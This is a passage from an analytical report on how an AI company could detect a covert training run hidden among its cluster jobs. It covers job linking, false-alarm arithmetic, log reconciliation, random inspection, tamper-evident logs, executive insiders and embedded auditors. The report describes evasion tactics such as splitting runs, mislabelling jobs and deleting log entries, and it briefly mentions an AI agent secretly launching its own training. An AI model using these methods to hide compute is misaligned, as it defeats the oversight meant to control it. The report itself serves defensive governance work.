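None of these experiments resembles the hidden run very closely. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time and Gargiulo and Kulp used one, and Seferis and Fist had already warned that public datasets of this kind don't represent frontier training. Encouragingly, Rahman and Tajdari found training on several chips easier to recognise than training on one, because of the traffic between chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the difference between training and use may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation as the two come to resemble each other and models do more of their work after training.

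### Training is normal at an AI company

A perfect detector of training would help an AI company less than it would help a regulator, because the company's clusters exist to train models. The best public figures are in *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), which covers six months of records from two clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory. On one of them, Kalos, pre-training made up 3.2% of jobs but 94.0% of GPU time. Evaluation jobs, which test a model's abilities, made up 92.9% of jobs and 0.8% of GPU time.

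A training detector on Kalos could rule out the evaluation jobs, but their small size already does that. The detector would still leave nearly all the computing under suspicion, because the hidden run is training in the same way as the approved runs, probably with the company's own program.

So the company has to link the jobs into runs, add up each run and look for an approval that covers it. Here it has far better evidence than a cloud company. Besides the usual scheduler records, the Shanghai laboratory kept hardware readings every 15 seconds and the text that the training programs printed as they ran. Combined with the file records that lineage tracking uses, these offer several ways to link two jobs:

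| Evidence that job B continues job A | Why it helps | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same program, folder and number of chips | People seldom change these in the middle of a run | A team may share one setup |
| B starts soon after A ends | A run that pauses for days takes much longer | A queue or a script starts jobs in turn |
| B opens a file that A wrote | Training can't continue without the saved model | Evaluation jobs open checkpoints too |
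| B's printed step count starts where A's stopped | Two separate runs would both start at zero | Someone may be repeating part of an approved run |
| Similar power and memory readings | They suggest the same kind of model | The company may train only a few kinds |

The company can easily tell evaluation jobs from continuations if it also checks what each job writes. Both read a checkpoint, but an evaluation writes a page of scores, while a continuation writes another checkpoint of the same size.

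Linking jobs to a single run doesn't establish whether the run was approved. If 72 jobs turn out to be one run and that run is in the project's plan, the review is finished. If the run isn't in any plan, the next step is to ask the person who submitted the jobs.

### What honest jobs look like

Anyone searching for unusual jobs needs to know what ordinary ones look like, and several organisations have published records from AI clusters. They all describe the same lopsided pattern, in which small jobs dominate the count and large jobs use most of the chips:

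| Cluster | Small jobs | Large jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, two research clusters with 24,000 chips | Less than one server: over 90% of jobs, under 10% of GPU time | 256 chips or more: 66% of GPU time on one cluster and 52% on the other |
| SAKURAONE, 800 chips | One server: 76.9% of jobs, 1.8% of GPU time | 17 servers or more: 3.3% of jobs, 73.3% of GPU time |
| Kalos, 2,416 chips | One chip: under 2% of GPU time | 256 chips or more: over 96% of GPU time |

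The Meta figures come from *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024), a study of 4 million jobs over 11 months. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) reports the same pattern for Perlmutter, a supercomputer for scientific research.

This pattern lets the company ignore most of its jobs when it starts looking for a hidden run. On a single server with eight chips, 720,000 GPU-hours would take more than ten years, so a small job can be a meaningful piece of the run only if it works with many others and exchanges data with them. The company can also use duration to narrow the search, since the median job at Shanghai lasted two minutes.

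Another clue is a small job that keeps its chips fully busy for hours. Konishi and colleagues report that on SAKURAONE, jobs on 17 to 32 servers had a median chip utilisation of 98.4%, while jobs on one server had a median of 23.4% because people used them for preparing data and testing. A small job with sustained high utilisation is therefore relatively uncommon, but it isn't suspicious in itself, because small training experiments show the same pattern.

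Cancelled jobs can also look suspicious when they are ordinary. They took 73.5% of GPU time on SAKURAONE, because researchers set a generous number of training steps and stopped when the model no longer improved. An analyst who treated every cancelled job as an attempt to hide something would have to investigate most of the cluster's work.

Long chains of jobs are also normal. Jobs on Meta's clusters may last at most seven days, and a higher-priority job can interrupt them after two hours. Kokolis and colleagues had to group jobs into runs to measure how much time was lost to failures, and noted that the jobs in a run can have different identification numbers. Failures are also frequent. The researchers' average failure rate for one cluster implies about 24 interruptions in a 30-day run on 1,000 chips, while their figure for jobs on 1,024 chips, one failure every 7.9 hours, implies about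 90. The hidden run's 72 pieces fall between these two figures.

The hidden run still differs from an honest one on such a cluster in two ways. When a hardware check stops a job, Meta's scheduler restarts it under the same number, so those interruptions don't create new jobs in the records. A seven-day limit would split a 30-day run into five jobs, not 72. An analyst could reasonably look for chains of jobs that are similar in length and all much shorter than the limit, because failures come at irregular times and would leave jobs of uneven length. That search would also pick out researchers who keep their jobs short because of the queue.

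Ordinary usage also changes over time. On SAKURAONE, the project spent its first months on jobs of 17 to 32 servers, then gradually moved to jobs of 3 to 16 as it turned from pre-training to fine-tuning. A program trained on the cluster's usage in January would have raised false alarms in March about researchers who had just moved on to fine-tuning.

### Five hundred false alarms a month

Suppose a company has a detector that scores each job by how much it resembles a piece of a hidden run. The company runs 50,000 jobs a month, a modest number given that one of Meta's clusters averaged 7,200 a day, and 72 of the company's jobs are pieces of the hidden run. The detector flags 95% of those pieces and 1% of the other jobs. Both rates are assumptions, since none of the studies above measured how well any method finds split runs, and they are rather generous.

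true flags = 72 × 0.95 ≈ 68

false flags = (50,000 − 72) × 0.01 ≈ 499

Only 68 of the 567 flags, or 12%, are correct, although the detector is right about 99% of the time. Honest jobs outnumber hidden ones by almost 700 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces more flags than the hidden run does. The share of correct flags depends mainly on the rate of false alarms:

| False-alarm rate | False flags a month | Correct share of all flags |
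|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,498 | 4% |
| 1% | 499 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 58% |
| 0.01% | 5 | 93% |

The first row is close to the rate at which Rahman and Tajdari's program misclassified other work as training. Telling training from other work is much easier than telling whether a job belongs to a hidden run.

If a reviewer needs fifteen minutes for each flag, 499 false ones take about 125 hours, most of a month's work for one person. That would be reasonable if there were a hidden run every month. If there were one in five years, reviewers would work through 30,000 false flags to find 68 true ones, and they would be unlikely to still be reading carefully by then.

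A second check would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. With the same error rates, it would cut the 499 false flags to 5 and keep 65 of the true ones, so 93% of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice the mistakes overlap. A researcher whose jobs run for a suspicious length of time will often also use a suspicious number of chips, for the same harmless reason. Two checks that come closer to being independent are whether a job continued from another job's checkpoint and whether any approval covers it.

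Leaving out small jobs also reduces the number of honest jobs that could be falsely flagged. If 3.3% of the company's jobs use more than 16 servers, as on SAKURAONE, that leaves 1,650 jobs a month, and a 1% false-alarm rate would flag only 16 honest ones. That rate is somewhat optimistic, because large honest jobs resemble the hidden run more than small ones do, so the detector will confuse them with it more often. At 10%, there would be 158 false flags, and 30% of all flags would be correct. The company would also miss a run on 128 chips, although that would take nearly eight months.

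The 95% detection rate is higher than the company needs, because a reviewer who properly follows up one flagged job can find the other 71 connected to it. If each job had only a 5% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, the chance of at least one flag would be 97.5%. But the jobs are nearly identical, so a detector that misses one will probably miss them all. A company could choose a stricter setting that catches fewer of these jobs and raises far fewer false alarms, but it should test that setting on several split runs built in different ways.

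### Scoring people and projects

The 68 true flags come from the same project or person, while most of the 499 false ones do not. The company can therefore count the flags for each project or person and compare each count with the number expected by chance.

The invented company's 48 projects average 1,042 jobs a month each, so at a 1% false-alarm rate an honest project collects about 10 flags. Chance moves that number by three or so in either direction. If all 72 pieces are in one project, it has about 78. The 500 researchers average 100 jobs each, and the comparison is starker still:

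| Unit scored | Number of units | Flags expected by chance in each | Flags where the hidden run is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 50,000 | 0.01 | 1 in each flagged piece |
| Project | 48 | 10 | 78 |
| Person | 500 | 1 | 69 |

With the alarm set at 25 flags, an honest project would trigger it by chance less than once in ten years. Reviewers would get one project to look at instead of 567 jobs. They would also see all the suspicious jobs together, with their times and sizes, which makes a chain much easier to spot than reviewing the jobs one by one.

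The calculation is too optimistic in one respect, because false flags aren't random. A researcher who always runs ten-hour jobs on 1,000 chips to get through the queue will have nearly every job flagged and will look exactly like the insider. The number of false alarms is therefore the number of people with unusual habits. If there are 20 of them, reviewers need to ask 21 people about their jobs in the first month, including the insider, and many of the answers will hold for later months. That is a tolerable workload, and much smaller than 499 new flags every month.

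The company should compare the number of flags for each person or project with the number expected for its volume of work. Someone who uses AI agents to submit 5,000 jobs a month will collect about 50 flags by chance.

Project totals are also less useful when the hidden run is spread across several projects. If it charged five projects equally, each would gain about 14 flags and reach 24, just below the alarm. One person might still have submitted all 72 jobs, or several people might have shared the work within one project. Scoring by both person and project makes the run harder to miss but raises a few more false alarms. If the run is spread across both people and projects, only links between the jobs themselves will help.

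To score by run, the company ranks the chains of linked jobs by total GPU-hours and asks who approved the largest. It doesn't need to estimate how suspicious each chain is, because the cluster's capacity limits how many large runs can exist. The invented cluster delivers 72 million GPU-hours a month, enough for at most 100 runs of 720,000 GPU-hours each. If approved work takes up 70% of that capacity, at most 30 unapproved runs of that size can fit in the rest, and a reviewer can check those in an afternoon.

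The bunching test from banking and purchasing shows whether an unusual number of jobs fall just below the threshold, so it could help reviewers decide when to look harder. But the ranking works even if no job is near the threshold.

The result then depends on how accurately the analyst links the jobs. If the analyst fails to join the 72 pieces, each one ranks far down the list with 10,000 GPU-hours. If the analyst joins jobs too readily, for example because they use the same program, the whole research staff's jobs merge into a few enormous chains with hundreds of owners. Missing a link is the worse error because it can hide the run altogether. Joining two honest runs by mistake takes a reviewer only a few minutes to resolve, because the owners can explain that the runs are separate. For large jobs, it therefore makes sense to link on fairly weak evidence, such as jobs from the same person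 in close succession, and let a human separate those that don't belong together.

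## Checking that every hour of computing is accounted for

Running totals, budgets and searches for linked jobs all depend on complete records. If someone starts a job without a record, or deletes the record afterwards, the job's hours are missing from every total. A company can look for such gaps by comparing its records with its hardware, much as accountants reconcile a firm's books with its bank statement.

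### Capacity, logged work and the remainder

A cluster can deliver a fixed number of GPU-hours in a month, and each one must have gone somewhere:

remainder = (chips × hours) − logged jobs − downtime − measured idle time

Here are invented figures for one month on the cluster of 100,000 chips:

| Item | GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips × hours | 72,000,000 | 100% |
| Logged jobs | 66,000,000 | 91.7% |
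| Chips under repair or switched off | 1,440,000 | 2% |
| Chips switched on but unused | 3,600,000 | 5% |
| Remainder | 960,000 | 1.3% |

The remainder here is large enough to contain the entire hidden run of 720,000 GPU-hours if none of its 72 jobs were in the log. But a remainder of this size also has innocent causes. Chips spend a few minutes between jobs loading programs and clearing memory, and a job on 1,000 chips that takes six minutes to set up uses 100 GPU-hours before its recorded start. Technicians also sometimes record a repair hours after they took a machine out of service.

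The company has to measure idle time separately from the job logs. If an analyst treats every hour without a logged job as idle, no hours are ever left unaccounted for, and a hidden run counts as idle time. Power and utilisation readings prevent this mistake, since a chip training a model draws far more power than an idle one. Downtime needs a similar check against repair records, because someone could mark working machines as broken.

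Checking each server separately works much better than checking one total for the whole cluster. An unlogged ten-hour job on 1,000 chips uses 10,000 GPU-hours, about 0.01% of the month's capacity, which is too little to notice in the total. But 125 servers would run at full power for ten hours with no job on record. If the rest of the unexplained time is spread evenly, each of the cluster's 12,500 servers has about 19 unexplained minutes a day. A program could ignore gaps of a few minutes and report any server that was busy for more than an hour without a job.

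Reconciliation also needs a correct count of the chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that computing is easier to monitor than data or algorithms because it requires physical equipment that people can find and measure. A company can check its list of chips against purchase invoices, and its rented chips against the cloud provider's bills. Employees can't edit the provider's records, so they are a useful independent source.

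Even a perfect reconciliation would not catch the hidden run described in earlier sections, because all 72 of its jobs went through the scheduler and their hours match the log. Reconciliation makes it harder to leave jobs out of the log, so an insider has to log them under a false description. The company then needs to check whether the descriptions are true.

### Dean and Larsen's proposal

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, separates the same two problems for outside auditors, who have to verify that the computing they can see matches what the company claims and that the company isn't hiding other computing from them. Lifland thinks nearly every plan for slowing AI development, including a rule that requires approval before training runs, needs both checks, because a company could otherwise break the rule on computing that nobody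 monitors.

Dean and Larsen worked out the procedure in November 2026. They want AI companies to move computing away from research that makes models more capable, and to prove that they have done so. The company would start with a database of all its workloads. For research jobs, this is the log that links related jobs and could also trace an agent's work back to a person. Entries for work done by finished models would list the model, the amount of text processed and the customer's or employee's access key.

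Staff and AI programs would then sort the workloads into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. The company would convert different chips to a common unit and estimate how much computing was idle, counting spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use. It would publish the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method and estimated error rate. An outside auditor would verify the report, which would list any discrepancy the auditor couldn't resolve. The report would also describe perhaps 30 projects drawn at random from those classified as not advancing capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be drawn.

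In the proposal's example, 7% of computing is idle. On the invented cluster, that would be about 5 million GPU-hours a month, seven times the size of the hidden run. An auditor who accepted the company's idle figure without measurements could therefore miss a run like that.

Much of this would also help a company guard against insiders. The company needs the same complete log, estimate of idle time and pointers between jobs, and could use them without publishing anything. Dean and Larsen expect publication to push companies to check themselves more thoroughly, because the chief executive and board would want to be sure they weren't signing a false statement.

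The classification is much less useful, because a secret language model is capabilities research, as is most research at an AI company. An insider could label the work correctly and nobody would question it. The random sample has the same limitation, since it covers only projects in the other category. If that category held 4% of the cluster's computing, as in the proposal's example, and included the hidden run, the run would make up a quarter of those hours and 30 draws would almost certainly find it. If the insider labeled the run correctly, it would never be sampled. A company looking for insiders should therefore sample all work and ask who approved it.

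### What the 6% measures

Dean and Larsen published two supplements about cheating. In the first, they argue that the basic procedure isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to get around it. The attacks that worry them most include using computing outside the company and misclassifying capabilities work. Both can happen without deliberate lying, when people interpret unclear rules in their own favour. In the second, they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure to cheat.

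That figure is an estimate for a proposal that nobody has tried, and Dean and Larsen write that they aren't very confident in any particular detail. It also describes the error in a company's published shares, so a company could log every hour and still be off by 6% because it misclassified some projects.

As an illustration, 6% of the invented cluster's monthly computing is 4.3 million GPU-hours, six times the hidden run. A regulator who wants to know whether a company uses 20% or 60% of its computing for capabilities could accept that much error, but an error that size could also hide several secret models. A company looking for one insider has to check individual servers and jobs, where a run that is only 1% of the total still stands out.

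### Random inspection

Sampling can test whether the descriptions in a log are true without anyone reading all of it. An inspector picks GPU-hours at random, finds out what the chip was doing in each and looks for the approval that covers the work. If a hidden run uses a share *p* of all the hours and the inspector makes *n* independent draws, then

chance of at least one hit = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

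If a run uses a share *p* of the hours, each draw misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* draws miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The hidden run uses 1% of the hours, so 30 draws have a 26% chance of hitting it at least once (1 − 0.99^30), and about 300 draws have a 95% chance.

A hit helps only if the inspector recognises it. Someone who reads the label "evaluation" and moves on will miss a training job that has that label. If the inspector recognises a share *q* of hits, *p* becomes *p* × *q* in the formula:

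| Share of hits recognised | 30 draws | 100 draws | 300 draws | Draws needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26% | 63% | 95% | About 300 |
| Half | 14% | 39% | 78% | About 600 |
| One in ten | 3% | 10% | 26% | About 3,000 |

The lower two rows are optimistic because they treat each hit as an independent chance to notice the run, but an inspector fooled by one of the 72 labels will probably be fooled by the rest. If that always happened, an inspector with a 50% chance of seeing through the label would have at most a 50% chance of noticing the run, however many hours they sampled.

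A company can estimate *q* by planting test runs without telling the inspectors, but it needs quite a lot of them. Even if inspectors recognised all of ten planted runs, they might still miss up to about a quarter of real ones, because inspectors who miss 26% of runs have a 5% chance of recognising ten in a row.

Splitting a job doesn't help hide it from an inspector who checks randomly chosen GPU-hours. One job of 720,000 GPU-hours and 72 jobs of 10,000 use the same number of GPU-hours, so the inspector is equally likely to pick an hour from the hidden work in either case. This holds only if the inspector samples hours instead of jobs. If the company runs 50,000 jobs a month, as in the previous section's example, a random sample of 30 jobs would include any of the 72 hidden jobs only about 4% of the time.

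Running more slowly doesn't help the insider either, though it helps against most of the controls considered so far. A limit on each person's monthly total, for example, never stops a slow enough run. Suppose inspectors draw 30 hours every two weeks, or about 60 a month. If the run takes one month, they have a 45% chance of hitting it. If the insider uses a quarter as many chips for four months, each draw is a quarter as likely to hit, but inspectors make four times as many draws, so the chance is still 45%.

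The work is manageable because most draws land on large, well-known runs. If approved runs use 70% of the cluster, about 210 of 300 draws will fall on them, and the inspector only has to confirm that each job belonged to an approved run. For the other 90, the inspector has to examine the code and the files the job wrote, and perhaps talk to the owner. At an hour each, those 90 would take one person just over two weeks.

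The inspector should pick a random chip from the inventory and a random hour of the month, then ask for the record of that hour. Sampling from the log instead would miss jobs that aren't in it. If the chip was busy and there is no record, the log has a gap. This procedure combines reconciliation and inspection.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a more demanding version in 2023, for governments that want to check that developers follow rules on large training runs. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in its memory, in a form that an inspector could retrieve later. Developers would keep enough information about each run to prove how the weights were trained. Governments would also track chip sales, so that nobody could build up a large stock without inspectors knowing.

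An inspector would then sample chips instead of hours, and splitting would make an insider easier to catch. If the hidden run stayed on the same 1,000 chips, an inspector would need to examine about 300 of the 100,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it. But a scheduler gives each new job whichever chips are free. If each of the 72 jobs ran on a random 1,000 chips, just over half of the cluster would have run at least one of them by the end of the month, and examining five chips would give a 97% chance of finding the run. This assumes that each chip saves at least one copy during every job and keeps it for a month. Such chips aren't ready yet, so for now a company has to rely on its ordinary monitoring software and the people who run it.

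### Who can change the logs

A log protects the company only from people who can't edit it. Most researchers can't, but the administrators who maintain the cluster often can. They may also be able to start programs on a machine without using the scheduler. An administrator could run a hidden job, for themselves or a friend, and remove the traces.

The usual remedy is to divide the work so that nobody who runs jobs also keeps the records. Purchasing has the same rule when it requires someone other than the cardholder to confirm that goods arrived. On a cluster, several systems produce independent evidence of the same job:

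| Record | Who might keep it | What an unlogged training job would leave there |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler's job log | Cluster administrators | Nothing |
| Chip readings | Security team | Hours of high utilisation |
| Power readings | Data centre staff | Hours of high power draw |
| Storage system's file log | Storage administrators | Large new files with no matching job |
| Approvals | Safety or finance staff | Nothing |

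An administrator who controls only the first record can delete the job there, but other records will still show that the chips were busy. To hide the job completely, the administrator would need help from people in three other teams. That protection disappears if one group has administrator rights on all five systems, which is otherwise a reasonable arrangement for a small company. Someone also has to compare the five logs, because without that comparison they are no better than a single log.

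The company can detect later changes to a log by using fingerprints, which are short numbers that a program calculates from text. Any change to the text gives a different number, and finding another text with the same number is practically impossible. Each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so if an administrator deletes entry 40, the fingerprint in entry 41 won't match entry 39. The administrator could recalculate every later fingerprint, so the company should send the newest one each day to someone outside the team, such as its auditor. The recalculated fingerprint would then differ from the auditor's copy.

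*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post about verifying agreements between rival states, calls for this kind of tamper-resistant evidence on each workload. It argues that totals, such as the operations used to train a model or the split between training and use, aren't enough to expose covert development. The argument also applies to a company, even though it doesn't face a hostile government, because a total can be right even when one of the jobs in it is not what its owner claimed.

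Fingerprints reveal later changes to an entry, but they don't help if the entry was false from the start or nobody wrote one. Checking chip readings and inspecting jobs at random are meant to catch those cases.

Outsiders sometimes find weaknesses in monitoring that its builders missed. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring and securing its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A company could likewise invite an outsider to try to run something that doesn't appear in its compute logs.

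### When executives control both

Dividing the work among teams protects against an administrator but not against someone all the teams report to. A manager who approves their own budget is a small example. A chief executive could order a secret run, tell the safety staff that it is confidential and have the security team exclude some servers from its reports. Every employee involved might believe the instruction was legitimate.

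Such a run may not be unauthorised from the company's point of view, because the chief executive usually has the authority to start it. The concern is that the board, regulators or the public were promised a review that never happened. Internal approval rules can't prevent this, because the chief executive can change them.

Dean and Larsen say executives could still deceive people even if companies published reports, so they want the figures published where false statements have consequences. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then moving as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a regulation with real penalties. To hide a run, an executive would then have to deceive the auditor and risk legal liability, as well as avoid questions from staff. That wouldn't stop someone who expects the secret model to make them untouchable, but it might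 discourage someone who only wants to get ahead of a competitor.

Staff are another safeguard. A run on 1,000 chips needs people who allocate servers, replace broken parts and pay for power, and any of them might notice that some machines are missing from the reports. They need to be able to tell a body that doesn't report to the chief executive, such as a board committee or a regulator.

### Outside auditors

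*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, using secure access to non-public information. It describes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Detecting a run that an executive wants to hide would require close to the highest level.

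Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a form of continuous access in September 2026. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies with access much like an employee's, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. He compared them to the government supervisors stationed in large banks, who can examine the banks' data and question their staff. Anthropic committed to the idea without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would do the same.

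On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. Their tasks are as follows:

| Organisation | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |
| METR | Dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed, and whether OpenAI's own systems can recognise it |
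| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough |

The assessors can see some of the same material as OpenAI's researchers, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. All of that would help them find a hidden run, but none of the four announced tasks is to check the company's compute records against its hardware.

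The limits on access matter even more. Apollo will look only at models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, and will speak to employees OpenAI selects, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI can also withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, although it agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. These terms may be reasonable for studying known models, but a hidden run wouldn't be on the agreed list, because whoever drew up the list either didn't know about the run or didn't want Apollo to know.

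Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. One of its questions is whether models subvert controls during internal use, which could cover an AI agent that secretly launched its own training jobs, but not an employee who did the same. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter visit of six weeks. Auditors who stay for a few weeks can still find older runs if the logs go back far enough and nobody has altered them, so restrictions on what auditors may open are a bigger problem for checking compute records than the length of the visit.

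Apollo did obtain the right to explain publicly how it worked and what it couldn't assess, which any compute auditor would need. Under terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. In a compute audit, reporting that the company refused to account for 1,000 chips would be nearly as informative as finding out what the chips were doing. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and the choice of organisations, but judged that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

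Anthropic has given METR access to internal data for a different purpose, to find out how fast the company's models were improving. METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, reviewing the data and interviewing employees, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR concluded that the pace had roughly doubled in a year, though Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail it could publish. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the review began well before the company promised embedded evaluators and was separate from that promise. Amodei has since published a second essay on what he thinks AI legislation should include and steps Anthropic has taken on its own, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*.

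A compute audit would need narrower access than these reviews, but with fewer exceptions. The auditor would need the full list of chips, the power readings and the job log, and could check any chip at any hour without asking the company first. The auditor wouldn't need to read every project's code, because the company could answer most questions by showing an approval and would have to provide more only when there wasn't one. This would expose fewer of the company's legitimate secrets than employee-level access does. The audit would fail if the company could declare some of the chips off limits.
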